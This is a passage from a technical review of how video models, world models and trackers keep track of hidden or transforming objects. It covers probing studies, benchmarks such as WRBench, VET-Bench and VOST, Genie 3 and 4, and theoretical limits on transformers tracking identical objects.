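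The probe has a similar weakness to the benchmark. Training on random jumps raised its result for a moving ball from 3% to 58%, although those scenes contained no lasting objects. Some of the released model's forgetting may therefore come from unfamiliar graphics. All the results for hidden balls use one drawing program, with a single speed and simple backgrounds. The trained predictor still found the ball in a box in 85 to 97% of scenes with backgrounds from real video, but the balls and boxes were drawn. Xie and Alanwar have not run the two-world test on films of real occlusion or tested the newer V-JEPA 2.1.

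Their training on natural video gives better evidence that this kind of model can learn to keep representing hidden objects. After 16,000 more steps with V-JEPA's usual masks, the large model continued to represent a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. When the researchers mixed in some container scenes and masks that hid an area starting partway through the clip, the model tended to place the ball where it was last visible. The training examples therefore affect whether a model predicts that a hidden object will keep moving or stay where it was.

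### Signs of impossibility inside the networks

Other researchers train a classifier to tell possible from impossible videos using a model's internal features, one layer at a time. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (February 2026) did this with IntPhys videos and V-JEPA 2's encoder. Accuracy was close to 50% in the early layers, rose sharply to between 85 and 95% about a third of the way through the encoder, and then declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAEv2 showed a similar rise.

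The researchers then stopped layers in that zone from combining information from nearby moments. Accuracy fell from 78% to 52%, while the model's ability to classify still images changed much less. The features that distinguished possible from impossible videos overlapped with those for the direction of motion no more than random features would. This suggests that the network doesn't use a general-purpose record of where each object is going to classify an event as possible or impossible.

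A network could contain a sign that something is wrong without keeping a lasting record of the object, which fits the results of Xie and Alanwar. The encoder had access to the whole clip, including the moment when an object failed to reappear, so it could compare the frames before and after an occlusion, much as Liu and Caesar's offline tracker does, without representing the object in between. The decline towards the output probably doesn't explain why V-JEPA 2 lost the ball, because a classifier could still read the ball's presence perfectly from the encoder's features.

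Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, studied video diffusion models, which generate a video by gradually removing noise. They ran this process backwards, from an existing test video to noise, and recorded the network's features along the way. A simple classifier using features from WAN, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, distinguished possible from impossible videos with 81% accuracy across IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71% for the large V-JEPA 2. The compressed video that the diffusion models start from gave only 50%, so the networks had produced the useful features. On IntPhys 2, accuracy fell to about 55–68% for both diffusion models and encoders.

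Like Cosmos's high scores on IntPhys, this casts doubt on the idea that only models trained to predict features become sensitive to impossible events. It is weaker evidence about memory, because these classifiers also used features from complete videos. To test which layers mattered, Esmati and colleagues added noise to them while WAN generated new videos. The classifier scored the videos as least plausible when the noise was in the early layers, although its readings were most accurate in the middle and later layers. The layers where impossibility is easiest to detect are therefore not necessarily the ones that most affect the generated video. This test is only partly independent, since the same kind of classifier judged the results.

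*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the high scores for diffusion models. On IntPhys 2, it counts a scene as correct only if both possible clips score as more plausible than both impossible ones, so guessing would give about 17%. The table shows the percentage of scenes correct with a linear classifier and with a more flexible one that can combine information from different moments.

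| Model | Linear classifier | Flexible classifier |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video (diffusion) | 50 | 48 |
| V-JEPA | 48 | 65 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 39 | 66 |
| VideoMAE | 31 | 74 |

The diffusion model matched or beat V-JEPA when the classifier was simple, as in Esmati and colleagues' study. It fell behind only with the flexible classifier, so much of the conflict may come from the choice of classifier. The test had only 51 scenes, so small differences mean little. But VideoMAE's 74% is well above chance, even though the same type of model kept almost nothing of a hidden ball in Xie and Alanwar's test. VideoMAE's features can thus help identify an impossible event in a complete video, even though its reconstructions leave out the hidden object.

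### Adding a memory

If the predictor fails to use information that the encoder has, giving it better access to earlier frames should help. *HERA* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) kept V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor fixed and added a small module that stores features from different parts of the visible video and passes relevant ones to the predictor. Accuracy on the main part of IntPhys 2 rose from 52.6% to 54.3%, or nine more correct pairs out of 506. This is weak evidence that access to earlier frames was the main problem. Accuracy on IntPhys 2 may also be a poor measure of whether the module improved memory, since Xie and Alanwar's container training did not raise it.

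Xie and Alanwar did not test any model with a built-in memory, so their probe has no successful case for comparison. *Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) examines such a model, FloWM, which stores features in a grid representing the floor of a room and shifts them across the grid to follow moving blocks. After receiving 70 frames, it had to track six blocks for another 70 steps with no further frames.

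A simple classifier that read one cell of FloWM's grid at a time found 66% of the blocks outside the camera's view, and a much larger one that read the whole grid found 89%. Chance is below 0.1%. The larger classifier may have computed some positions itself, so its score may overstate how much FloWM had stored in the right place. FloWM's grid can shift only along the two axes of the floor, one cell at a time, and the larger classifier found only about 4% of the blocks that moved diagonally. Further training on more varied movement raised this only to 11%.

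## Do video generators and world models preserve what leaves the view?

Video generators and world models can often show an object again after the camera turns away and back, but they don't reliably show what should have happened to it in the meantime. If a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away, it may still be on the floor when the camera returns, it may have vanished, or there may be two cats. Lu, Zhu and colleagues found this weakness in all 23 generators they tested (*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, 2026).

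### Four ways to keep an unseen object

The simplest memory is a window of past frames. Google's Genie 3 creates its world frame by frame from a text description, the user's actions and what it has already generated (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025). It doesn't need an explicit 3D model of the scene. Its visual memory reaches back as far as one minute, which is 1,440 frames at 24 frames per second.

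Suppose a memory of this kind holds only the last 60 seconds of frames. If a red ball has been out of view for 59 seconds, the oldest stored frames still show it. After 61 seconds none do, and the model can only generate something that fits the scene. A user who glances at the ball every 50 seconds will keep it in memory indefinitely, but each new view is copied from the previous one. If each copy had a 95% chance of preserving a scratch on the ball, the scratch would survive ten glances about 60% of the time.

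The text description can hide this kind of forgetting. If it mentions a red ball, the model can draw another red ball long after it has lost access to every frame that showed the original. An object's return is therefore better evidence of memory if the description never mentioned the object.

A program can also store selected views and retrieve them when the camera points the same way again. This removes the fixed time limit, but the store keeps growing. In *Persistent Computational State*, Lin (2026) found that the store of a model called WorldMem grew by about 37 kilobytes for each frame kept. The program eventually has to delete some frames, and deleting the oldest would bring the time limit back. Lin found that it worked better to keep the frames most relevant to the place the user was returning to.

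Other programs store a 3D map of the scene. Gen3C, for example, builds one from a source video and projects it into each new view. A map can keep a sofa in the right place from any angle, however long ago the camera last saw it. But a map, like a stored view, records surfaces as they were when the camera saw them, so a candle that burned down out of view will still be full length in the map.

The remaining option is for a program outside the video model to keep an explicit record of the world, as a conventional video game does. *WorldRuler* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records each object's identity, position and attributes, together with rules for changing them. If the player pulls a switch that opens a gate out of view, the program immediately changes the gate's entry to "open". When the gate first comes into view, the program makes the video model draw it open.

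To do this, the program reads the gate's current state from the features the video model is about to turn into a picture. If a stands for those features, the reading is ŝ = Aa + b. The record supplies the correct state s*, and the program replaces the features with

a′ = a + B(s* − ŝ)

where B satisfies AB = I. A new reading then gives Aa′ + b = ŝ + (s* − ŝ) = s*, so the features now register as "open". A further learned adjustment, which cannot change this reading, helps the rest of the gate's appearance to match. The equation guarantees the reading but not the picture. If the gate still looks closed in the finished video, the program keeps "open" in its record and tries to correct the picture in the next stretch.

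In a system like this, object permanence comes from the record, and the video model only has to draw the result. The record can keep an object for any length of time and through a saved game, but it covers only the objects and attributes that somebody included. An ice cube in the record will melt only if there is a rule for melting. The program also needs an object's location before it can control how the object first looks.

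### Turning the camera away and back

Lu and colleagues' benchmark, WRBench, has 25 families of scenes, such as a cat in a bedroom. Each family has four versions of an event, which differ in whether something moves to a new place and whether it changes in place, for instance by folding or tipping over. A model receives the opening view and a description of the event, and the camera either stays still or turns away and comes back. Some models also receive a source video, a 3D map or an exact camera path.

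Two vision-language models score the results. One checks whether the target left the view, came back, and is clear enough to judge. If so, the other answers a fixed set of yes/no questions about the target's position and state, and the score is the average probability it gives to the right answers. For example, if the cat should be on the bed and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for "Is the cat on the bed?" and 0.3 for "Is the cat on the floor?", the score is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75. A score of 0.62 therefore doesn't mean that 62% of the videos were right, and a judge that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would produce scores around 0.5. Lu and colleagues compared the scores with human judgments on 136 pairs of videos in which the target returned. On the target's state, the automatic judge clearly favoured the opposite video from the human raters in only eight pairs.

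The 23 models produced 9,600 videos. In 2,073 of them (22%), the target left the view and returned in a form that could be judged. In the rest, it never left the view or didn't come back in recognisable form. The table shows some of the models.

| Model | Main control or extra input | Videos with a judgeable return | State score while visible | State score after return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen3C | 3D map | 73.0% | 0.558 | 0.640 |
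| InSpatio World 14B | Source video | 62.3% | 0.668 | 0.664 |
| ReCamMaster | Source video | 58.5% | 0.535 | 0.616 |
| LiveWorld | Camera or action controls | 39.6% | 0.541 | 0.600 |
| HyDRA | Source video | 33.2% | 0.500 | 0.445 |
| Wan-Fun 2.2 A14B | Camera or action controls | 17.6% | 0.625 | 0.649 |
| LingBot-World (action version) | Camera or action controls | 6.4% | 0.719 | 0.725 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | Text only | 6.3% | 0.759 | 0.642 |

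Models with a fuller record of the original scene brought the target back much more often, but they were not much better at showing it in the right state. Gen3C produced four times as many judgeable returns as Wan-Fun 2.2 A14B, but the two models scored almost the same on the target's state.

Lu and colleagues conclude that when a target returns to view, current systems show it as it was when it left, as if the event had paused. Ma and colleagues tested for the same failure with burning matches and poured water. The WRBench score alone can't establish that the event paused, because a video can score badly whether the cat froze on the floor or landed on the wrong piece of furniture. The frame-by-frame examples include frozen targets, but also targets that disappeared or came back as duplicates.

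The table also suggests that some of the errors have nothing to do with hiding. In 14 of the 23 models, the state score was higher after a return than while the target was visible. The two scores come from different sets of videos, so the difference doesn't show that looking away helps. But a model that can't show a cat jumping onto a bed in full view will probably also get the ending wrong after a camera turn. To measure the effect of hiding, researchers would have to compare the final state of the same event with and without the turn.

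The models' failures are more telling because the description they were given included the cat's jump onto the bed. In principle, they could have generated the right ending without using memory.

WRBench provides little evidence about commercial generators that accept only text instructions for the camera, because they tend to keep the target on screen. Only 3.3% of Kling 2.6's videos contained a return that could be judged. WanX2.1 I2V Turbo had the highest state score after a return, at 0.777, but that score is based on only 1% of its videos.

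### Changes in place and larger models

These models score lower when an object changes in place than when it moves somewhere else. After a return, Gen3C scored 0.711 on events in which the target moved and 0.559 on events in which it changed in place. InSpatio World scored 0.720 and 0.591. Across the models, adding a move to an event raised the state score after a return by 0.038 on average, while adding a change in place lowered it by 0.068.

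Lu and colleagues think that a move gives the model a new position to follow, which it can fix relative to the furniture around it. A towel folded in place has no new position. Gen3C's map adds to the problem because it contains the unfolded towel. But changes in place also lowered scores while the target was in view, and the largest drop, 0.114, was in the score for the target's visible position. The models are therefore bad at drawing these changes as well as remembering them.

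Lu and colleagues could compare two pairs of models of different sizes, both built on the open video generator Wan. The larger models did no better at preserving the outcome.

| Model | Videos with a judgeable return | State score after return |
|---|---|---|
| Wan-Fun 2.1, 1.3 billion parameters | 13.8% | 0.657 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1, 14 billion parameters | 18.2% | 0.621 |
| Wan-Fun 2.2, 5 billion parameters | 12.0% | 0.664 |
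| Wan-Fun 2.2, A14B | 17.6% | 0.649 |

These differences are too small to show that size does harm. One version of LingBot-World produced about 500 videos, since its 30 judgeable returns made up 6.0% of the total. If the Wan-Fun models each produced as many, each score rests on between 60 and 91 returns. The larger models may also have brought back targets in difficult scenes where the smaller ones never produced a return, which would lower the larger models' average. Still, there is no sign of the improvement one might expect from ten times as many parameters.

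Models failed in different ways depending on their kind of memory. Those that used stored maps or source videos replayed the scene as it had been. LiveWorld, which simulates hidden objects forward in time, sometimes showed two copies of the subject when it returned to view. HyDRA, which retrieves stored information about objects that have left the view, followed the requested camera path more accurately than any other model but had the lowest state score after the camera returned. When HyDRA had to show something it had not observed, it produced images that resembled its training videos.

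Lu and colleagues recommend a memory that records what changed as well as where things were. They also propose training models first on long videos, so that they learn how hidden events end, and then on precise camera control. They have not tried this. WorldRuler already records changes, but its rules determine how events end, so it does not have to learn how hidden events unfold.

### Finding the object again is easier than updating it

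*MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares generated videos with footage that shows what really happened. In each of its 360 clips, a target goes through a process, leaves the view and comes back changed. The researchers rendered 196 of the clips in a game engine, where a simulated observer turns away and later sees the target again. They filmed the other 164 indoors, panning the camera away from a process, such as powder being poured, and then back. Game engines can't accurately simulate many of these processes, which depend on properties such as viscosity and elasticity.

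Chen and colleagues tested ten generators and concluded that none reliably kept its memory of an object while the object was out of view. They based this on several measures, some of which are poor tests of whether the object is in the right state.

The Object Reappearance Score uses SAM 3 to search for the target by name in every frame after its return. It multiplies the share of frames in which SAM 3 finds the target by SAM 3's average confidence in those frames. If SAM 3 finds a cup in 80 of 100 frames with an average confidence of 0.9, the score is 0.72. The score could be the same if a full cup came back empty or a different cup appeared in its place.

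Another measure compares the first frame of the generated video with the frames after the object comes back into view, and gives a higher score the more similar they are. This makes sense for a walking robot, which should look the same when it returns, but a model that wrongly keeps a melting ice cube intact can also score well.

The most relevant measure uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer yes/no questions about each video, including whether the target kept its identity and reached the right state while out of view. Chen and colleagues removed questions that Gemini got wrong on the real footage, and questions whose answers didn't reveal known errors in a set of bad videos. People then agreed with Gemini on 92.9% of a sample of answers. But that sample came from the real footage, which has no errors to find, so the agreement is weaker evidence that Gemini notices mistakes in generated videos.

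A generator can also make a video look consistent by barely moving the camera, but such a video doesn't test its memory. MemoBench therefore scores camera movement separately, and WRBench excludes videos without a return when it scores the returned target.

### Human ratings of hidden and solid objects

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark from September 2026, WROP, deals mainly with objects that something else covers, which is closer to the experiments with infants. It has 150 computer-generated tasks in six families. Three families concern permanence:

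- An object passes behind a screen and should come out the other side.
- A moving screen covers a group of objects, which should be unchanged when it moves away.
- An object goes into a container, which may then move or change places with another.

In the other three, which concern solidity, an object meets a barrier with a gap that may be too small for it, loses its support and falls, or collides with something else.

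In one task, two marked boxes close over different objects and swap places. A model that remembers only which object started on the left will put it on the wrong side. The model is given 2.5 seconds of video and must produce another 2.5 seconds, so these tasks test memory over a much shorter time than a minute-long walk through a generated world.

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models. Four continue a video directly, three take it as reference material and seven edit it. Twenty people compared the results in pairs without knowing which model had made them, and the researchers turned their choices into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. The probability that people prefer model A to model B is

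1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is a model's rating. Two commercial systems that take reference videos tied for first place at about 1,724. Zhang and colleagues' own model, PWM-WROP, came third with 1,680 and was the best of the four that continue a video directly. A difference of 44 points means that people would prefer PWM-WROP to one of the leaders about 44% of the time, although it produces much smaller pictures, at 320 by 192 pixels.

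PWM-WROP also had much more relevant training. Its training set contains 10,000 examples of each of the 150 tasks, and the test uses two new examples of each. Its rank therefore shows that a generator can learn these particular events from examples. A fairer test of what it learned about objects would use kinds of events absent from its training set.

Elo ratings are also relative, so even the best of the 14 models could still get most of the tasks wrong. According to Zhang and colleagues, video generators typically fail by making objects vanish behind a screen and come out in an impossible place, or by letting objects pass through solid barriers. The study had 20 raters and two questions for each task, which are too few to draw strong conclusions about any single task, and the overall ratings combine permanence with solidity.

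### Genie 3 and Genie 4

Google's Genie models run in real time, so a user can walk away from something and decide when to come back. Google DeepMind (2024) said that Genie 2 could remember parts of the world that were out of view and keep a world consistent for up to a minute. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that Genie 3's worlds stay "largely consistent for several minutes".

A world can look consistent for several minutes even though the model retains any one view for only one minute, because the user keeps seeing parts of the world again and the text description stays the same. The memory limit matters more for object permanence. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* gives the same one-minute limit for changes caused by particular interactions. heise online's *Genie 3* describes a demonstration in which a character paints a wall, turns around and looks back to find the paint in the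 same place.

Google announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. That seems to contradict the earlier claim of several minutes, probably because the comparison is with the trial version of Genie 3. *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (虎嗅网, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, makes that comparison, citing The Verge. Google had opened a prototype based on Genie 3 to paying subscribers in the United States in January (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*).

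Genie 4 also works with a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which monitors the generated scene, breaks a complex event into steps and keeps the scene following them. If a stove catches fire, for example, smoke should appear, then the sprinklers should start and people should react. A written plan could help with the failure that WRBench measures, because the language model could record that the fire has spread while the user is in another room. Google's demonstrations don't show whether it does this reliably.

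There is little independent evidence so far about the Genie models, which WRBench did not include. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) lists errors that viewers spotted in Google's footage. A castle tower changed from square to round within about 11 seconds, a second castle appeared as the camera moved, and a motorcyclist who started without a helmet acquired one. These are scattered observations of selected clips, so they show that such errors occur but not how often. According to Popular AI, Google acknowledges that object permanence can drift in longer sessions and that it shortened the demonstration sequences.

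### Does the software around the model throw the world away?

Lin argued in July 2026 that the software used to run models partly causes the forgetting that researchers blame on the models. Companies usually run generative models one request at a time, and the software frees the memory used for each request once the model has answered it. This does little harm with a chatbot, because the software can reconstruct what it deleted by processing the saved text again. But a world model's output also depends on random noise, so repeating the same actions with different noise produces a different world.

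Lin tested this by saving a model's state, sending the model elsewhere, then restoring the saved state and continuing. For all three models tested, the saved state included the state of the random number generator. The rest was the current frame for Cosmos3, the store of past views and the camera's position and direction for WorldMem, and the internal record of recent context for a third model. Each model's continuation exactly matched a run that never went elsewhere. The table gives the average similarity to that run for Cosmos3, where 1 is a perfect match.

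| What Lin restored | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.941 |
| Random number generator only | 0.935 |
| Frame only | 0.983 |
| Both | 1.000 |

Saving and restoring a state took about 0.012 milliseconds, compared with 1.85 seconds to generate the next step. Saved states are also clearly useful for planning. A robot's planner may try a different action at each of 100 points in an imagined sequence. Without saved states, it has to replay the sequence from the beginning each time, which takes 5,050 steps in total instead of 100.

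Lin's conclusion that the models had the necessary ability all along goes too far. Cosmos3 predicts the next frame from the current one, so once the ball is out of the picture, nothing the model uses contains it. Lin's program brings the ball back by storing the old frame and supplying it again, which gives no reason to think that Cosmos3 could have retained the ball itself. Restoring an earlier state also undoes any changes made since then. If the user turned away from the ball and opened a door, the door would be closed again.

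The argument is stronger for a model such as WorldMem, which has its own memory. If the software deletes that memory between requests, the model loses information it could have kept, and saving the memory is an easy fix. But such deletion can't explain most of the WRBench failures, because the camera leaves and returns within a single video, usually with no break at which the software would delete anything.

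Lin claims more narrowly elsewhere in the same paper that the software can return a world unchanged but can't simulate hidden events. Returning the world unchanged is enough for a parked car, but a cat restored mid-jump would continue from where it was when the camera turned away, and WRBench would count that as an error.

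## How do models decide that two sightings are of the same object?

Most current systems decide mainly by appearance, so whatever looks most like the stored object counts as that object. This rule fails when different objects look identical, or when the same object changes appearance, as an apple does when someone slices it. In March 2026, vision-language models did no better than guessing at following one of three identical cups. The tracker SAM 2.1 scores 83% on the last quarter of ordinary videos, but 32% when the target has been cut, broken or reshaped.

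A program could rely on something other than appearance. The table compares four possible rules.

| Rule for "the same object" | One of three identical cups | An apple cut into slices |
|---|---|---|
| Path: unbroken movement links the two sightings | Works if the program follows every swap | Works if the program follows every slice |
| Appearance: it looks as it did before | Can't choose between the cups | Loses the white slices |
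| Category: it is still the same kind of thing | Can't choose between the cups | Depends on whether slices count as an apple |
| Parts: it consists of what the earlier object was made of | Right in principle, but no single picture shows which cup is which | Every slice counts |

### Three identical cups

Suppose a video shows a ball going under the first of three identical cups in a row. Someone swaps the cups at positions 1 and 2, then those at positions 2 and 3, which moves the ball to position 2 and then to position 3. If the same swaps happen in the opposite order, the ball ends at position 2, because the first swap doesn't move it. Both videos end with the same picture, so a model can find the ball only by following the swaps.

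A model can match objects by position alone if the frames are close enough together in time. Suppose several cups are always at least 10 cm apart and none moves more than 4 cm between frames. In the next frame, each cup is within 4 cm of its old position and every other cup is at least 6 cm from that position, so there is only one way to match them. In general, if objects can move up to a distance d between frames, they must stay more than 2d apart to guarantee a single match.

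*Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) introduces a test of this kind called VET-Bench. It has 50 computer-generated videos of cups and 50 of face-down playing cards, each with three objects and five swaps in about 12 seconds. Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4.6V-Flash got 34% right, and Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B got 30%. Guessing would get 33% on average, and usually between 24% and 43% on 100 videos, so the four scores and the differences between them are consistent with guessing.

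Most of the models were nearly perfect when nobody moved the cups, so they could report where a hidden ball was. Their accuracy fell sharply after one swap and soon reached chance. It was also at chance with only two cups, although the answer then depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Unlike the other models, the Gemini 3 models often failed on clips without swaps, describing a long series of swaps that never happened and then giving the wrong cup. When Liu and Lee asked where the ball was at the start, the same models were almost always right.

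The written reasoning shows where the stronger models went wrong. Gemini 3 Pro listed the swaps one by one and updated the ball's position correctly after each, but some of the swaps it listed did not happen in the video. Weaker models wrote only that the cups moved around, or gave an answer with no reasoning.

Earlier tests overstated how well models do this. The Perception Test (2023), a large set of real videos with questions, includes 189 cup games in its test portion. In some, the cups are transparent or look different, and two videos end with someone lifting the cups. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the full dataset. Liu and Lee removed the clips with such clues and those without a swap, and kept only games with three cups. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on the remaining 65 videos. Another benchmark draws arrows on the frames to mark each swap, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could reach 56% by reading the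 arrows.

The frame rate may account for some of the failures on VET-Bench. Some models receive only one frame per second, and Liu and Lee made each swap last two seconds because they considered two frames per swap enough. But their own condition requires identical cups to stay more than 2d apart, where d is the farthest a cup moves between frames. If two cups a distance L apart trade places in two seconds, each has to move at least L/2 in one of those seconds. Then 2d is at least L, but the cups are never more than L apart during the swap. The frame from the middle of the swap shows two identical cups passing each other, without showing which came from the left. However, Liu and Lee also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 500 cup videos at eight frames per second, and after 60 passes it was still guessing, even on those videos.

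A moving camera creates a similar problem with objects that stay still. Suppose five identical cubes lie in a row and the camera shows the first three, then the last three. Adding the two counts gives six, and taking the maximum gives three. To get five, a program has to work out that the middle cube appears in both views, and because the cubes are identical, it can tell this only from the cube's position in the scene. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL fail badly at counting cubes in scenes like this. A version with a still camera confirms that the failure is not due to an inability to recognise cubes.

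### A fixed number of layers

Liu and Lee also give a mathematical reason why long shell games are hard for transformers, the type of network behind these models. From one frame to the next, the movements of the objects amount to a permutation, which sends each position to a new one. The whole video applies these permutations in order:

π = π_{T−1} ∘ … ∘ π₁ ∘ π₀

A program can save time by combining neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, so that 1,024 permutations take 10 rounds. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the video, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

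NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows logarithmically with the size of the input. Earlier work showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, which covers circuits of fixed depth. Liu and Lee proved that tracking five or more identical objects is NC¹-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in NC¹. Their proof builds on David Barrington's 1989 result that it is NC¹-complete to decide whether a sequence of rearrangements of five items puts them all back in place. Liu and Lee turn any list of swaps between neighbours into a video of those swaps, so a program that could track the objects could also solve Barrington's problem.

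If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as most researchers believe, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five identical objects through videos of every length in a single pass. A transformer can avoid this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. The limit also doesn't apply if every object looks different, because the model can then find the target in the last frame without following it through the video.

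This proof doesn't explain the scores on VET-Bench. It applies to five or more objects and videos of unlimited length, whereas the models failed with two cups and began to fail after a single swap. Liu and Lee's other explanation fits the failed training run better. With two cups, a program that is unsure whether one of the swaps happened has only an even chance of being right, however well it followed the others. Partial progress therefore brings almost no reward, so training by small improvements gets little guidance.

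### Writing the path down

Liu and Lee got much better results from Molmo2, an open model whose developers had trained it extensively to track objects. When they asked only where the queen of hearts was at the end, Molmo2 gave a one-word answer and did no better than guessing. When they asked it to track the card, it wrote the card's coordinates every half second. They then trained it to write the coordinates first and take its answer from the last ones, which raised its accuracy on VET-Bench to 91%. The training used 300 text examples with made-up coordinates and no video, and it took three minutes on one graphics processor.

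Training without video can't have taught Molmo2 to follow a swap, so it must already have been able to. It lacked a way to use its tracking when it answered questions. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote out intermediate steps, so steps alone are not enough. Liu and Lee think the difference is that Molmo2's steps give an exact place at an exact time, while a step like "the left cup swaps with the middle one" is easy to get wrong and hard to check against the video.

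Molmo2's remaining errors were jumps, in which the written path moved from one cup to an identical one. Such errors should add up in longer games. If each of the five swaps carried the same independent risk, a score of 91% would mean that Molmo2 followed each swap correctly about 98% of the time. After 20 swaps, it would still be on the right cup in about 69% of games, not counting games in which it lost the cup and returned to it by chance.

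People can follow identical objects without writing anything down. Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm (1988) showed people ten identical objects moving at random and asked them to track some of the objects. People could track up to five, and in one experiment they were 87% accurate. Pylyshyn and Storm calculated that people would have reached only about 40% if they had attended to the targets one at a time, so the visual system seems to follow several objects at once. Liu and Lee suggest that eye movements help people in the way that written steps help a model, but the participants in the 1988 study had to keep their eyes on a fixed point.

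Scholl and Pylyshyn (1999) found that people could also track such objects behind occluders, as long as each object disappeared gradually at the occluder's edge. Tracking became much worse when the objects shrank to nothing instead. But Pylyshyn (2004) reported that people who could still distinguish the targets from the other objects were often unable to tell which target was which.

### Sliced apples and cracked eggs

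When an object changes, an appearance rule makes the opposite mistake and treats the object as gone. *Breaking the “Object” in Video Object Segmentation* (Tokmakov, Li and Gaidon, 2023) introduces VOST, a collection of 713 clips in which people cut, peel, break or mould things. Under the parts rule chosen for VOST, everything that comes from the original object keeps its identity, so the yolk of a cracked egg is still the egg. Where the whites of several eggs ran together, nobody could tell which white belonged to which egg, so the scoring ignores that area.

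In practice, a person labelling the clips can apply the parts rule only by following each piece from where it started, so the rule depends on the path each piece takes. The trackers of the time relied on stored appearance. One of the best, AOT, averaged 80% overlap with the true mask near the end of clips from DAVIS 2017, where objects keep their general look, but 36% on VOST. Tokmakov and colleagues found that methods did worse the more they relied on static appearance, and contrasted this with human vision, in which an object file can stay attached to a thing while its look changes completely.

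Later trackers make the same kind of mistake. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations*, found that more than 70% of the pixels that SAM 2.1 marked as the target in VOST were correct, but that it found only about 55% of the target's pixels. It mostly loses pieces and less often adds things that don't belong. Their system, TubeletGraph, tries to recover the lost pieces:

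1. It divides the first frame into regions and tracks all of them.
2. When a region appears later that no existing track covers, it starts a new track there.
3. It accepts the new region as part of the target if the region passes two tests. The region must lie close to where SAM 2.1's alternative guesses place the target, and its image features must resemble the target's in a way that reflects what kind of thing it is.

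When someone pulls a sheet of foil from a box, for example, the sheet passes both tests. The person's hands pass the first because they are close enough, but fail the second because they are the wrong kind of thing. Sun and colleagues base the second test on category, assuming that a chrysalis can turn into a butterfly but not into a bird. However, they report that this test adds only a little to the first, so TubeletGraph works mainly by nearness.

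Sun and Hariharan (2026), in *Efficient Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations*, replaced the category test with a path test. Their system, FluxGraph, tracks a new region backwards to the start of the video. If the region came from the target, this backward track should overlap the target's own track. The system averages the overlap over all the earlier frames and accepts the region if the average is above 0.1. The foil sheet's backward track had an average overlap of 0.76 with the box, while the hands scored 0.0002.

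The table gives the average overlap with the true mask, in per cent, for the last quarter of each video. VSCOS is another set of clips of people changing objects. *M3-VOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset of the same name, with 479 videos that include melting, freezing and spreading smoke. DAVIS 2017 is a control, because its objects don't transform.

| System | VOST | VSCOS | M3-VOS | DAVIS 2017 |
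|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2.1 | 32.4 | 66.9 | 59.3 | 83.0 |
| ReVOS | 25.3 | not given | 66.5 | 84.8 |
| TubeletGraph | 36.7 | 72.2 | 64.1 | 82.6 |
| FluxGraph | 36.8 | 70.7 | 63.8 | 83.2 |

FluxGraph's path rule does about as well as TubeletGraph's category rule, and FluxGraph is more than three times as fast. The rule still depends on appearance, because SAM 2.1 tracks backward by comparing frames. But a slice changes little from one frame to the next, so a series of these comparisons can link it to the apple even when the two look too different to match directly.

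ReVOS, the system that came with M3-VOS, also tracks objects backwards through the video. This is based on the idea that things usually become more disordered as they change, so a scattered object should be easier to follow in reverse, as its pieces come together. ReVOS did best on M3-VOS but worse than SAM 2.1 on VOST, so the idea doesn't help with every kind of change.

Vision-language models also have trouble with these videos. In *DynaVis*, Newman asked several of them questions about clips from VOST and a set of instructional videos, such as how many times someone folded a bag or where an object ended up. Accuracy on questions about counting and location fell as low as 6 to 14%. The counting questions required an exact number and offered no answer choices, which makes low scores more likely. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems of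 late 2026.

### Taking a coffee pot apart

Some objects can be taken apart and reassembled. *Taking Apart and Putting Together* (Gardenal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a moka pot that someone unscrews into three parts and then puts back together. VOST's rule would label every part "the pot", which is little use to a robot that needs the filter. SAM 2.1 sometimes keeps one label for all the parts and sometimes loses track of a part.

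Gardenal and colleagues record the changes in a graph instead. An object with two or more successors has split into parts, and one with two or more predecessors has been assembled from parts. The reassembled pot gets a new entry, but its links lead back through the parts to the original. The system doesn't have to choose between "same pot" and "new pot", because the graph contains its history.

The hard part is telling a real split from occlusion. A hand in front of a pen also divides the visible pen into two pieces. Their system, TIPO, gives SAM a random point on each piece and checks how far the mask that SAM draws from it extends. It then scores each way of grouping the pieces by multiplying, over all groups,

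inner × (1 − external)

where "inner" is the share of the group that a mask drawn from one of its pieces covers, on average, and "external" is the share of the pieces outside the group that these masks also cover. For two pieces of equal size, the scores in the ideal case are:

| What happened | Score for "one object" | Score for "two objects" |
|---|---|---|
| A hand covers the middle, and each mask covers both pieces | 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 | [1 × (1 − 1)]² = 0 |
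| The pen has come apart, and each mask covers only its own piece | 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 | [1 × (1 − 0)]² = 1 |

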